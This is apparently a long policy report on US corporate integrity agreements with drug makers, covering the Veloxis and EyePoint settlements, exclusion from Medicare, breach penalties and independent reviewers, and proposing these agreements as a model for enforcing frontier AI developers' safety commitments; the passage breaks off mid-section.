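# Corporate integrity agreements in the drug industry as a model for binding AI developers to safety commitments

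## What a corporate integrity agreement is and how a company comes to sign one

A corporate integrity agreement is a contract between a health care company and the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, whose office polices fraud against the government's health programmes. A company signs one as part of settling a fraud investigation. For five years it must run a compliance programme on the inspector general's terms, report on itself every year, and pay an outside firm to review its conduct. In exchange, the inspector general agrees not to bar it from Medicare and Medicaid for what it did. Drug makers, hospitals, nursing homes, laboratories and doctors' practices all sign these agreements.

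Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65, disabled people and people with kidney failure. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together, covers disabled people and people with low incomes. When a company is barred from federal health programmes, which lawyers call "exclusion", those programmes stop paying for anything it supplies. A firm that sells mainly to American patients could lose much of its market.

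According to *About Corporate Integrity Agreements*, published by the inspector general's office (HHS-OIG), the purpose of a corporate integrity agreement is to strengthen a company's compliance programme so that it prevents future problems, or at least finds, reports and corrects them. The office does not ask for an agreement in every case.

### The laws behind the cases

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government or causes someone else to submit one. The second provision matters most for drug makers because pharmacies and hospitals usually submit the claims. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each violation. The Act also lets a private person with evidence of fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. These whistleblower suits are called qui tam suits.

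The Anti-Kickback Statute, which dates from 1972, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer or pay anything of value, including meals, trips and gifts, to induce someone to buy, order or recommend a product that a federal health programme may pay for. It addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays the doctors who choose drugs, which can increase what the government spends on them. Any claim that results from a kickback is also a false claim, according to *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

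Other cases concern the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors may prescribe it for others, but the company may not promote it for them. Prosecutors can charge such promotion as misbranding, because a drug's label must give adequate directions for its intended use, and a label has no directions for a use the FDA never approved. The promotion can also lead to false claims, since Medicare and Medicaid generally pay only for approved uses and uses that certain reference works support. Misbranding covers other failings too. The Department of Justice's *Drug Maker Aegerion Agrees to Plead Guilty* describes a charge that Aegerion misbranded its drug Juxtapid by, among other things, failing to follow a safety plan of the kind the FDA requires for some risky drugs.

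### From whistleblower suit to settlement: Veloxis

Veloxis Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, sold Envarsus XR, a drug that stops the immune system from rejecting a transplanted kidney. Patients take such drugs for as long as the kidney lasts. Envarsus had a list price of roughly $800 to $1,200 a month. A generic with the same active ingredient cost $200 to $400, though patients had to take it twice a day instead of once. According to the Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America v. Veloxis Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), sales were poor, so from about 2017 the company courted doctors and pharmacists who could get Envarsus onto a hospital's list of permitted drugs or, ideally, make it the hospital's default.

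Much of the courting was illegal. Between 2016 and 2023 Veloxis paid health professionals more than $800,000 in consulting fees and related expenses, often for work they had not done. It flew them to resorts for "advisory boards" and paid for their spouses to come. One executive told a surgeon that he needed prescriptions, "Lots of them." The law firm Goodwin's *$46 Million Veloxis Settlement Yields Record Sunshine Penalty* (2026) adds that an employee recognised "massive overbilling" in a surgeon's invoices but approved them because the surgeon's group "will help us." Veloxis also paid specialty pharmacies a monthly fee for each patient on the drug. The contracts described the fees as payment for data and patient support, but typically nobody at Veloxis looked at the data.

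A company called Toulsor1 filed a whistleblower suit in federal court in Massachusetts on August 21, 2020. Such suits begin under seal, which gives the government time to investigate before the defendant learns of them. The kickbacks went on until June 2023, almost three years after the filing. On June 29, 2026, the government formally joined part of the case to settle it. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* credits Veloxis with cooperating: the company identified incriminating documents for investigators, dismissed people responsible, obtained the chief executive's resignation and hired a new chief compliance officer.

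The resolution, announced on August 10, 2026, cost Veloxis just over $46 million:

- $34.45 million for false claims, of which $21.2 million went to the federal government and $13.2 million to states;
- $1.55 million for failing to report payments to doctors to Open Payments, a public register that Congress created in 2010;
- a $10.04 million criminal penalty, under a separate deal with prosecutors.

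The false-claims figure shows how the bargaining works. The settlement labels about $19.7 million of it as restitution, so Veloxis paid 1.75 times that amount. *Cooperation, Compliance, and Consequences* (2026), from another law firm, Mintz, puts the usual settlement at twice the government's losses, or one and a half times for a company that cooperates. Mintz reads the Veloxis multiple as close to two.

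Veloxis admitted the facts, which is unusual. Mintz attributes this to the venue, since Massachusetts is one of a handful of federal districts that typically insist on factual admissions. GAO notes that in most cases no court has ruled on the conduct and the company has admitted nothing. The typical agreement thus rests on allegations that the inspector general believes it could prove and the company has chosen not to fight.

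### Two negotiations at once

The Justice Department handles the money and any criminal charge, while the inspector general's lawyers handle the integrity agreement. Officials from both offices told GAO that they often negotiate with the company separately, sharing information as needed. An integrity agreement usually takes one to four months to negotiate.

In one paragraph of the settlement, the inspector general gives up the option of excluding the company from the health programmes for the conduct in the case. This release is in return for the company's obligations under both the settlement and the integrity agreement, and it takes effect once the company has paid. If a court convicts a company of a crime related to the health programmes, the law requires exclusion and the inspector general cannot waive it.

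EyePoint, a Massachusetts company, went through the same process over a much smaller sum. It sold Dexycu, a drug injected into the eye to treat inflammation after cataract surgery. Medicare paid surgery centres separately for the drug, but many commercial insurers paid little or nothing, so some centres would not buy it. EyePoint offered to cover their losses on patients with commercial insurance or privately run Medicare plans. It also gave out thousands of free samples. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with EyePoint treats these benefits as kickbacks because they induced centres to buy a drug that they then billed to federal programmes.

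The whistleblower in that case sued in December 2021. By the end of 2025, EyePoint had set aside about $4.7 million based on its talks with the Justice Department. On February 26, 2026, it reached a separate agreement in principle with the health department, under which it would sign a corporate integrity agreement and the department would not seek exclusion. The integrity agreement took effect on July 13, and the settlement is dated July 17. The company paid the federal government $4.66 million, exactly twice the restitution figure, and the whistleblower received 17% of that payment.

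EyePoint had stopped marketing Dexycu in the United States by January 2023, three and a half years before its agreement began. Veloxis signed its agreement three years after its last kickback. An integrity agreement therefore governs how a company sells its products in later years, and seldom interrupts the misconduct that led to it.

Many settling companies never receive such a demand. The inspector general judges how much risk a company poses to the programmes based on its conduct, its behaviour during the investigation, its efforts to improve and its record. The riskiest companies face exclusion. With the lowest-risk companies, the office keeps its power to exclude them but takes no further action, as it did 260 times in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 among entities that had settled with the Justice Department. Officials told GAO that since 2014 they have generally pursued agreements with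 larger companies only where the programmes lost at least $1 million, unless patients were at risk.

### What the company takes on

HHS-OIG gives the following as the common elements. The company must:

- hire a compliance officer and appoint a compliance committee;
- write standards and policies;
- train its employees;
- retain an independent review organization, the outside firm that carries out the reviews the agreement calls for;
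- set up a confidential channel for staff to disclose problems;
- restrict the employment of people whom the government has excluded;
- report overpayments, government investigations and "reportable events", such as a probable violation of law;
- send the inspector general an implementation report and then a report every year.

The agreement also sets stipulated penalties, which are fixed sums for each breach or day of breach. A material breach, meaning a serious or repeated failure, is by itself a ground for exclusion under the agreement. Officials work from templates, and they told GAO that some terms are not negotiable, including the compliance officer, the annual reports and the inspector general's access to the company.

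Each agreement adds duties that fit the offence to the standard template. Parts of HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Veloxis appear to respond to the criminal charge. Before hiring a doctor as a consultant, Veloxis must document why it needs one. It must pay at preset rates that reflect fair market value and make sure the consultant does the work. Its compliance staff must audit at least 25 consulting arrangements a year, or 20% of them if that is more. They must also spend at least 20 full days a year travelling with sales representatives and listening to what they tell doctors. Similar rules cover the specialty pharmacies, including a requirement that Veloxis use any data it buys.

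Veloxis has 90 days to put most of the programme in place and 120 days to file its first report. Before the end of the fourth year, it must write a plan for which parts of the programme, if any, it will keep after the agreement ends. If it sells the business while the agreement is in force, the agreement binds the buyer unless the inspector general grants an exemption.

HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with EyePoint uses much of the same wording, although EyePoint paid about a tenth as much as Veloxis. The size of the fraud evidently has little effect on the basic structure. Both agreements also have recent additions about artificial intelligence. EyePoint must include someone responsible for AI on its compliance committee. Veloxis must state in each annual report whether it used generative AI in its compliance work or in writing the report, and confirm that it checked the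 results.

### How many there are, and with whom

GAO counted 652 new agreements between July 2005 and July 2017, about 50 a year. The count includes a shorter version for small practices, which now usually runs three years and made up about a quarter of the total after 2010. A Justice Department settlement accompanied 619 of the agreements. The inspector general reached the other 33 alone, using its power to exclude.

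Drug makers were about 6% of the entities, with 37 agreements, but they accounted for $11.8 billion of the $19.2 billion in associated settlements. Settlements averaged roughly $320 million per drug-maker agreement and $12 million for each of the rest. Two settlements in 2012, of $2 billion and $800 million, made up nearly a quarter of the drug makers' total.

More than half of the agreements were with small practices, hospitals and nursing homes, and the most common allegation was billing for services that nobody had provided. Experience with a clinic's billing is weak evidence of whether the same contract can restrain a large company with thousands of sales staff. Only a few dozen of the agreements were with companies of that kind.

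Corporate integrity agreements remain in regular use. HHS-OIG's *What's New* (2026) lists at least eleven new ones between January and mid-November 2026, including one with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics on November 12.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Veloxis signed a deferred prosecution agreement in the same week as its integrity agreement, and the two are easy to confuse. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge in court, hold off pursuing it while the company keeps its promises, and drop it at the end if the company has kept them. Veloxis is charged with conspiracy to violate the Anti-Kickback Statute, and the term is three years. The whistleblower's lawyers, Phillips & Cohen (2026), describe the agreement as a promise to obey the law under threat of a full criminal case. The integrity agreement lasts two years longer, is overseen by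 the inspector general instead of the prosecutors, and is backed by the threat of exclusion. It also specifies in far more detail how the company must run its business from day to day.

A consent decree is a court order that both sides have agreed to. The court keeps authority over it, and a company that disobeys can be held in contempt. The FDA has used such decrees against manufacturers with persistent quality failures. No court supervises an integrity agreement. Under its agreement, Veloxis can take a dispute to an administrative law judge inside the health department and then to the department's appeals board, but it has given up the right to go on to the courts.

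Regulation applies to every company in an industry, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Under Open Payments, for example, every drug maker operating in the United States must report what it pays doctors. Veloxis must follow the same rules as its competitors, but it also signed an agreement that requires it alone to post a letter on its website telling doctors about its settlement and giving them a number to call if a sales representative misbehaves.

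### Two forms the inspector general gave up

The present form won out over two lighter ones, which the inspector general had phased out by 2010. Officials explained the reasons to GAO.

The Certification of Compliance Agreement was a three-year agreement for companies whose compliance programmes already had the basic elements. The company described its programme in a declaration and then certified each year that it was maintaining it. It did not have to file detailed annual reports, and without them the officials found the certifications difficult to verify. These agreements also took considerable work to draw up, so they saved less effort than one might expect.

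The Settlement Agreement with Integrity Provisions failed because it was hard to enforce. It imposed fewer duties than today's agreements and was attached to the Justice Department's settlement. If a company broke its promises, the inspector general had to go through the Justice Department, which had to persuade a court that the company had breached the settlement before anyone could act. Officials called this process costly. Today's agreements are separate from the settlement, and the inspector general can demand penalties under them directly.

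This is the agency's own account of its choices, and GAO did not test whether companies behaved better under the newer form. But the reasons are practical and come from the people who had to run the contracts. Current agreements still require signed certifications, but they also include annual reports, outside reviews and a right of inspection.

### Why compare AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Several of these companies have published safety frameworks, in which they state which dangers they test their models for and what they will do at each level of risk. The company writes the framework and can usually rewrite it. If outsiders have only the company's word that it has followed the framework, they are in roughly the same position as the inspector general was with the certification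 form. Corporate integrity agreements are a long-running attempt to turn a company's promises about its own conduct into duties that someone else can check and enforce, so they are a natural place to look for provisions to borrow. The fit is imperfect because a drug maker signs after an investigation and under threat of losing a large customer, and an AI developer may face neither.

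## Exclusion from Medicare and the penalties for breach

Companies sign integrity agreements to avoid exclusion, so an agreement's force depends largely on how likely exclusion is and how much it would hurt the company. Health lawyers often call exclusion the "economic death penalty" because losing federal business is so damaging, although an excluded drug maker may still sell to patients whose care the government does not pay for.

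### Mandatory and permissive exclusion

Exclusion is mandatory after a conviction for any of four kinds of crime: a crime related to a federal health programme, patient abuse or neglect, felony health care fraud, and certain felonies involving controlled substances. The ban lasts at least five years and can be permanent. It covers the whole company, including drugs that had nothing to do with the crime and drugs that patients cannot get elsewhere. *The Exclusion Illusion*, a critique by the WilmerHale lawyers Ogden and Cook, points out that this rule effectively moves the decision from the health department to the prosecutors. Once prosecutors choose a listed charge and win a conviction, nobody can weigh what patients will lose.

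Permissive exclusion is at the inspector general's discretion and can rest on any of 16 statutory grounds. The ground behind most integrity agreements covers false claims and kickbacks. It allows the inspector general to exclude a company based on its own finding that the company committed the offence, without a conviction or even a criminal charge.

A conviction for paying kickbacks brings mandatory exclusion. Prosecutors deferred the case against Veloxis, so there was no conviction, and the inspector general could sign a corporate integrity agreement instead of excluding the company.

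Congress created the power to exclude in 1965 for hospitals and similar facilities and extended it to doctors in 1977. Drug and device makers do not usually bill Medicare themselves, and the department did not treat them as subject to exclusion until 1998, when it reinterpreted its authority. In the full text on Mondaq, Ogden and Cook complain that the department did this without new authority from Congress.

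Until 2026 only the inspector general could use these powers. On July 20 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, would share them, according to LeadingAge's *Secretary Kennedy Extends Exclusion Authority to CMS*. The law firm McDermott noted in *CMS enforcement arsenal expands to share OIG's exclusion authority* that the announcement came without a formal delegation or any guidance. By late October HHS-OIG was publishing answers to questions about the joint arrangement. O'Connell (2026), in *CMS Gains Exclusion Authority*, calls the change a potentially significant shift in enforcement. It could also weaken the bargain behind an integrity agreement, because the inspector general's promise not to exclude a company protects it less if a second agency can exclude it for the same conduct.

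### The scale of responses

When exclusion is permissive, the inspector general places each settling company in one of five risk categories. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) described the categories when the office began publishing them. GAO reported how often the office had used most of its responses to companies in these categories.

| Risk | Response | Typical case | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Exclusion | Severe harm or loss, or a poor record | 65 entities with Justice Department settlements, from fiscal year 2011 to about 2017 |
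| High | Heightened scrutiny | The company refused an agreement that the office thought necessary | 11 times in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 |
| Medium | Integrity agreement | The company will accept outside oversight | About 50 a year from 2005 to 2017 |
| Lower | No further action, with the power to exclude held in reserve | Small losses and little continuing risk | 260 times in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 |
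| Low | Release of the power to exclude, without conditions | The company reported itself, or already owes enough duties to a state or the Justice Department | 42 times in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 |

The office issued the criteria on April 18, 2016, to replace a 1997 policy. They start from a presumption that the office should exclude the company, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OIG Releases Revised Policy Statement on Exclusion Authority*. The company's conduct and record can then move it down the scale. Officials told GAO that they do not give the risk factors fixed weights. A very large financial loss or a single case of egregious harm to patients might put a company in the top category, even with little else against it. The criteria do not bind the office, so a company cannot confidently predict its category.

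Companies in the "heightened scrutiny" category turned down an agreement that the inspector general thought they needed, yet they can still bill Medicare. The inspector general's office may audit or investigate them, and it has referred some to CMS for reviews of their claims. Since October 2018 it has also published their names. The first two named were dental businesses, ImmediaDent of Indiana and Samson Dental Partners, according to Waters Kraus' *After Settling for Millions, Companies Remain on U.S. High Fraud Risk List* (2019).

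Refusals are uncommon. Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year In Review* counts three entities that refused an agreement and went on the list in 2025, while the office signed 15 new agreements. HHS-OIG posted the latest update to the list on October 21, 2026, covering refusals through the end of fiscal year 2026. The list weakens the idea that a company must choose between signing and exclusion, since some companies have done neither and instead faced bad publicity and closer auditing.

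### What happens after a breach

Once a company has signed, the inspector general enforces the agreement in stages:

1. The staff member who oversees the agreement contacts the company and asks for whatever is missing. Late reports are the most common failure.
2. If that does not work, the office sends a letter demanding stipulated penalties. The amounts run from $1,000 to $50,000 per violation, and companies cannot negotiate them. A late annual report costs $2,500 a day, or $1,500 under the shorter agreement for small practices.
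3. The company pays and corrects the failure, or appeals within the health department, first to an administrative law judge and then to the appeals board.
4. For a material breach, the office sends a notice that it intends to exclude the company. Besides repeated or flagrant violations, material breaches include failing to disclose a reportable event, failing to hire an independent review organization and ignoring a demand for penalties.
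5. If the company does not cure the breach, the office sends a notice of exclusion. The company has 25 days to ask for a hearing.

A company that does not respond can go from a penalty demand to exclusion within months. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* reports that Charter Home Health failed to file its second annual report. The office demanded $280,500 in March 2020, gave notice of material breach in May and excluded the business in August.

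A company can delay the consequences of a breach by contesting the penalties. Friendship Home Health failed to repay Medicare money that its independent reviewer had said it owed, and the inspector general demanded $1,322,500 in November 2018. The company lost before the judge in October 2019 and before the appeals board in June 2020. The inspector general excluded its owners in January 2021, 26 months after the demand. The board also ruled that if a company misses several repayments, the daily penalty runs separately for each one, so the total can grow quickly.

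Disputes over even small penalties can take a year to resolve. Azizulah Kamali, a California doctor, appealed a $22,000 penalty for an incomplete report. The office sent its demand in April 2024, and an administrative law judge upheld it in April 2025, according to HHS-OIG's *ALJ Upholds OIG's Demand for Stipulated Penalties from Dr. Azizulah Kamali* (2025).

### Penalties and exclusions from 2005 to 2017

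The best figures on how often the inspector general has used these powers come from GAO, which examined the office's database. For the 652 agreements signed between July 2005 and July 2017, the office sent 41 letters demanding stipulated penalties, and never more than seven in a year. The demands ranged from $1,000 to more than $3 million, with a median of $18,000.

In all, the office collected about $5.4 million. More than half came from Kindred Healthcare, which paid $3.07 million in 2016 because it had not corrected billing errors in its hospice business. Everyone else together paid about $2.3 million over 12 years.

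The office sent ten letters giving notice of material breach, half of them to a single company. The letters concerned only six agreements. The office then excluded four entities, none of them a drug maker: a medical equipment supplier, a national chain of dental clinics, a practice management company and a medical group practice.

The low number of penalties could mean that the agreements are working or that the office is missing breaches. Officials told GAO that most companies comply and that the office prefers to fix problems before it penalises anyone. But the office can only penalise breaches it knows about, and it learns of many of them from the company's own reports, so the figures cannot show how rarely companies breach their agreements.

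The standard penalties are also trivial for a large company. At $2,500 a day, a drug maker that filed its annual report a year late would owe $912,500, about 0.3 percent of the roughly $320 million that drug makers paid on average to settle their cases.

### The children's dental chain

The largest exclusion for breach in the period GAO reviewed was that of Church Street Health Management, which ran the Small Smiles clinics and treated mostly children on Medicaid. In 2010, its corporate predecessor signed an integrity agreement and settled a False Claims Act case for $24 million over allegations that its dentists had performed unnecessary or substandard procedures on children.

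Under the agreement, an independent quality monitor reviewed the company's clinical care. May and Gitterman (2014), in *A Wake-Up Call For Cos. With Corporate Integrity Agreements*, report that the monitor made more than 90 site visits. The inspector general also imposed financial penalties and forced the company to give up one clinic. Between March 2012 and January 2014, the inspector general sent the company five notices of material breach. In the last two, as HHS-OIG lists them, it accused the company of failing to report serious problems with patient care, train staff and refund overpayments, and of submitting false certifications.

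On March 7, 2014, the inspector general issued a notice of exclusion. In April the company agreed to a five-year ban, which began on September 30. The ban was delayed for the patients' sake, because the clinics treated hundreds of thousands of children and the company needed time to sell or close them in an orderly way. Until then, the quality monitor stayed in place. The company had to warn patients at least 30 days before closing a clinic, and it could sell only to buyers with no connection to it.

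The case shows that the inspector general will exclude a national company, but also that doing so can be slow and difficult. Two years passed between the first breach letter and the notice of exclusion, even though the alleged victims were children and a monitor regularly visited the clinics. The office also had to plan for the patients who would lose their dentist. If it excluded the only maker of a drug, patients might have no other source for it.

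### Enforcement since 2017

HHS-OIG's public list, *Stipulated Penalties and Material Breaches*, showed 46 actions from 2013 to August 2025, none involving a drug manufacturer. The closest cases were a $15,000 penalty against Exactech, a medical device maker, and a $12,500 penalty against a specialty pharmacy. The largest companies on the list besides Kindred include DaVita, a dialysis provider, which paid $450,000 in 2015.

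Eight of the 46 actions were exclusions, five of them after GAO's period ended. Those five were all against small businesses: two suppliers of prosthetics, an ambulance company and two home health operators. Most of the excluded businesses had ignored a demand or given up on their appeals. In 2015 the office excluded a physical therapy practice that had not repaid $32,295 and had filed none of its reports on time. A large drug company would be unlikely to let matters reach that point, since it has lawyers to answer the letters and could easily pay such sums.

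The list also has no entries between September 2021 and April 2025. Entries then resumed, and the office was still updating the page in November 2026.

The most serious recent case is Oglethorpe, which operates psychiatric hospitals. It signed an integrity agreement in January 2021 after an earlier fraud settlement. According to the Department of Justice, it then kept Medicare overpayments found by claims reviews that it had ordered itself. In July 2025 the company, its founder and two other executives accepted exclusion for ten years. The Department of Justice's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M* dates the start of the ban to July 2026 and gives violation of the integrity agreement as the reason. Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) compares the case to the dental chain's. Both companies agreed to their exclusion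 and waived their right to appeal.

Oglethorpe's ban is twice as long as the dental chain's and also covers the people in charge, so the government is clearly still willing to use its exclusion power. But both companies ran clinics or hospitals, so neither case shows how the government would treat a drug maker with an irreplaceable product.

### Whether the threat is credible

Katrice Copeland, a legal scholar, argued in 2012 that exclusion does not deter drug makers that break the marketing rules again and again. The argument has five steps:

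1. Medicare and Medicaid spend more than $60 billion a year on prescription drugs, so a drug maker cannot afford to lose them.
2. Exclusion covers everything the company makes, even if it promoted only one drug illegally. Patients, employees and shareholders would suffer for something they did not do, and the harm would far exceed the harm from the illegal marketing.
3. The government is therefore unwilling to exclude. When a company breaks the rules while already under an agreement, the government takes another fine and signs another agreement.
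4. The fine and the cost of compliance come to much less than a company can earn by marketing a drug illegally.
5. A company that understands all this has little reason to stop.

On this view, the agreements are a reasonable response to a first offence, but the only harsher penalty for a second is so severe that the government will not impose it.

GAO's figures and the inspector general's list support the claim that the office does not exclude drug makers for breach. They also support the complaint that the office has no effective penalty short of exclusion. It can impose stipulated penalties, but these are far too small to matter to a company with billions in sales. The claim about profits is harder to judge because it depends on what companies earn from illegal marketing and how often they are caught. The history of repeat offenders, covered in a later section, is more direct evidence on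 that claim.

Copeland proposed four penalties to fill the gap, alone or alongside an agreement. The government could make the company fund clinical trials, hold corporate officers personally liable, or order compulsory licensing, which lets other firms make a patented drug without the owner's consent. It could also use targeted exclusion, which would spare most of the company's products. Compulsory licensing would let patients keep the drug while the offender lost its monopoly. May and Gitterman report that the inspector general's office had publicly raised a similar idea, taking away patent rights in a settlement. Under targeted exclusion, if the excluded drug has no substitute, the patients who need it are no better off than under a full ban.

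Ogden and Cook also note that drug companies are almost never excluded, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the threat is too strong. Hardly any drug or device maker could survive exclusion, they argue, so a company will accept almost any settlement that avoids it. Even an indictment is dangerous, because a conviction would make exclusion automatic. They compare the effect to the indictment that destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The government would also lose something by excluding a major drug maker, but Medicare, unlike the company, would survive.

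As a result, Ogden and Cook say, courts seldom test the government's theories. Annual fines on drug companies rose by more than 800% in a decade, while companies learned the limits of the law from settlements instead of judgments. Ogden and Cook add that companies and people who risk a trial often win, which suggests to them that the government's cases are weak.

That last point is doubtful. Defendants with good cases are more likely to go to trial, so their success is weak evidence about the cases that settled. Exclusion is also not the only reason to settle, since triple damages under the False Claims Act would frighten many boards on their own.

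They propose that a company should not face exclusion if an outside body has certified its compliance programme as meeting a high standard. Companies without a certificate, and individuals who were personally at fault, could still be excluded. This would give every company in the industry a reason to build a good programme before it got into trouble, which integrity agreements cannot do. But it would rely heavily on the certifier, because a company whose programme was impressive only on paper could break the law knowing that it no longer faced exclusion, its largest risk.

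The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the threat of exclusion can push a company to settle even if it is too weak to prevent the offence. Ogden and Cook describe a company that is already under investigation. Prosecutors can bring a charge that leads to automatic exclusion, and even a small chance of ruin will push the company to settle. Copeland describes a company deciding whether to break the rules in the first place, or to break them again under an agreement. That company would be excluded only if it were caught and the government then chose a penalty that it has almost never chosen.

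### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate how rare exclusion can be before it stops deterring. Suppose a company that cares only about the average outcome would gain $1 billion by marketing a drug illegally. It has a 30% chance of being caught. If caught, it pays a $2 billion fine and has a probability *q* of also being excluded, which would cost it a further $20 billion.

The expected cost of breaking the law, in billions of dollars, is:

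0.3 × (2 + 20*q*) = 0.6 + 6*q*

If the government never excludes anyone, *q* is zero and the expected cost is $600 million. The company still profits by $400 million on average, even though the fine is twice what it gained. Compliance pays only when 0.6 + 6*q* is greater than 1, so *q* must exceed about 6.7%, or one exclusion for every 15 companies caught.

Real cases will differ, but the one-in-15 figure is useful to compare with the record of exclusions. Ogden and Cook say that drug and device companies are virtually never excluded, even though they have every reason to stress the danger. If the invented figures were realistic, a company that knew this history would break the law.

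The share of companies the government would have to exclude depends heavily on the chance of detection. With a 20% chance, it would have to exclude 15% of the companies it caught, while with a 50% chance the fine alone would cancel the gain. Better detection can therefore substitute for harsher punishment without putting any patient's access to medicine at risk.

By the same arithmetic, one of Copeland's middle penalties would be enough in the original example if it added about $1.33 billion and the government imposed it every time. That is a fifteenth of the $20 billion cost of exclusion, so a government reluctant to exclude a company might well be willing to use it.

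The example leaves out the people who make the decision. An executive may collect bonuses from the illegal sales and leave before the company is fined. Even a heavy penalty on the company may not deter that executive, which is one argument for excluding individuals.

### Excluding executives instead of companies

An excluded executive is practically unemployable in the drug industry, because most drug companies depend on federal money. Patients can still get the company's drugs when an executive is excluded. *Executives Should Think Twice Before Accepting Pleas 'Relating to Fraud'* (Gitterman, 2013) reports that the inspector general's office has said excluding executives lets it "influence corporate behavior without putting patient access to care at risk".

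The leading case is *Friedman v. Sebelius*, which arose from the marketing of OxyContin. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding because employees had told doctors that the painkiller was less addictive than others. The company faced about $600 million in monetary sanctions. Three of its executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding under the responsible corporate officer doctrine and gave up about $34.5 million in pay. The Supreme Court has held that an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct certain violations of food and drug law, and failed to do so, can be guilty without having known about them. The prosecutor and the judge recognised that there was no proof the three had known of the false marketing.

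Four months after their sentencing, the inspector general told the three that it planned to exclude them for 20 years, a term later reduced to 12. The statute allows exclusion for a misdemeanour "relating to fraud", and the dispute was over whether a crime that requires no intent to deceive could qualify.

On July 27, 2012, the federal appeals court in Washington decided two things:

- It upheld the inspector general's power to exclude the three. Their convictions were factually related to fraud, because the company's misbranding was fraudulent, and that was sufficient.
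- It did not uphold the 12-year term. The ban was three times as long as those in comparable past cases and four times the statute's usual starting point, and the inspector general had not explained why. The court did not rule that 12 years was too long.

The court refused to rehear the case that November, and in December the question of how long the ban should last went back to the inspector general. The decision left the office with broad power to exclude executives, as long as it gives reasons for an unusually long ban.

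In 1996 Congress added another ground, which lets the office exclude officers and managers of a convicted or excluded company even if they have not been convicted of anything themselves. Under guidance from October 2010, the office presumes in favour of exclusion if the person knew or should have known about the misconduct. By 2013 it had used this ground only about 30 times, mostly against the owners of small businesses.

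In November 2010 the inspector general excluded Marc Hermelin, the former chief executive of KV Pharmaceutical, before prosecutors had charged him. Hermelin was also the majority owner, which put the company at risk of exclusion. After he gave up his stake, the inspector general did not pursue KV. The person responsible was out of the industry and the company could keep supplying its drugs, which is roughly the result Copeland calls for.

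The office then went further and proposed to exclude Howard Solomon of Forest Pharmaceuticals because of his position at a company that had broken the law, although nobody had charged him with a crime. The proposal alarmed executives well beyond the drug industry, and the inspector general dropped it without explanation.

Ogden and Cook call it unfair to end the career of an executive who did nothing wrong and may even have tried to prevent the offence. Gitterman warns that excluding executives this way could keep capable and honest people out of senior jobs. Both objections are strongest when the executive did not know about the offence, as in the Purdue case, and much weaker when the executive ran the company that broke its agreement. In 2026, Oglethorpe, its founder and two of its top executives were all excluded for ten years.

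## Independent reviewers and monitors

The inspector general relies on its own small staff and on outsiders with access to the company to find breaches that the company does not report.

Lawyers and journalists often use "monitor" for several roles with different powers. An independent review organization is an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy that runs specified tests, usually once a year. A quality-of-care monitor is a clinical team for companies whose fraud affected patients, such as the children's dental chain. GAO describes one assigned to examine a company's internal quality controls and its response to problems with care. A court monitor checks whether a company is obeying a judge's order, and Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, has had one since 2020. The inspector general also assigns one of its own lawyers or analysts to each agreement and calls that person the monitor.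 "Staff monitor" below means this government employee.

| | Who chooses | Who pays | What they may see | Who gets the report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review organization | The company, unless the inspector general objects | The company | Records and staff needed for the set tests | The company and the inspector general | Not routinely |
| Quality-of-care monitor | The inspector general, after consulting the company | The company | Clinics, patient records and staff | The inspector general and the company | Not routinely |
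| Court monitor (Purdue) | Appointed under a court order | The company | Whatever bears on the order | The court and the company's board | Yes |
| Staff monitor | The inspector general | The government | The company's reports, records and premises | The inspector general | No, apart from penalties and breaches |

Review organizations do most of the outside checking. About 95% of the 652 agreements in GAO's study required at least one formal review, and the inspector general's database listed a review organization for 394 of them.

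### What a reviewer does at a drug maker

GAO examined in detail the reviews required by 32 agreements. Nineteen required a review of the company's claims for payment, including four that required it every quarter. Eight required an "arrangements review", which covers payments and other deals between the company and anyone who could send it business. Three required a review of whether patients had needed their heart catheter procedures.

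Only two of the 32 agreements were with drug makers. A drug maker seldom bills Medicare, so a claims review would have little to test. HHS-OIG's 2007 agreement with Purdue was meant to promote compliance with the FDA's requirements as well as those of the health programmes. A reviewer at a drug maker therefore has to examine how the company markets its drugs and whom it pays.

In a systems review, the independent reviewer studies the company's written rules and how staff propose, approve and track a payment or a piece of marketing. In transaction tests, the reviewer checks whether staff followed those rules in a number of actual transactions. Drug makers' agreements typically call for transaction tests every year and a systems review in two of the five years, or when the company changes its systems.

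The Veloxis case illustrates what each part can catch. In a systems review, a reviewer would check whether the company had rules for hiring and paying consultants like the rules in its new agreement, and would report any that were missing. In the transaction tests, the reviewer would pull individual contracts and look for the statement of need, the fee calculation, the invoice and the finished work, which should reveal any payment made for work that was never done.

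Some bad payments would still get through. For example, the inflated invoices that a Veloxis employee knowingly approved had a proper approval on paper. To detect the problem, the reviewer would have to read the employee's messages or interview people who knew, and a reviewer checking that paperwork is complete has no particular reason to do either. The method is good at finding missing controls and careless staff, but much weaker against people who know the rules and prepare the file to satisfy them.

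### What a sample of 50 can show

The inspector general has explained its sampling rules most fully for claims reviews. As HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ*, in a version archived in January 2017, set them out, a claims review went as follows:

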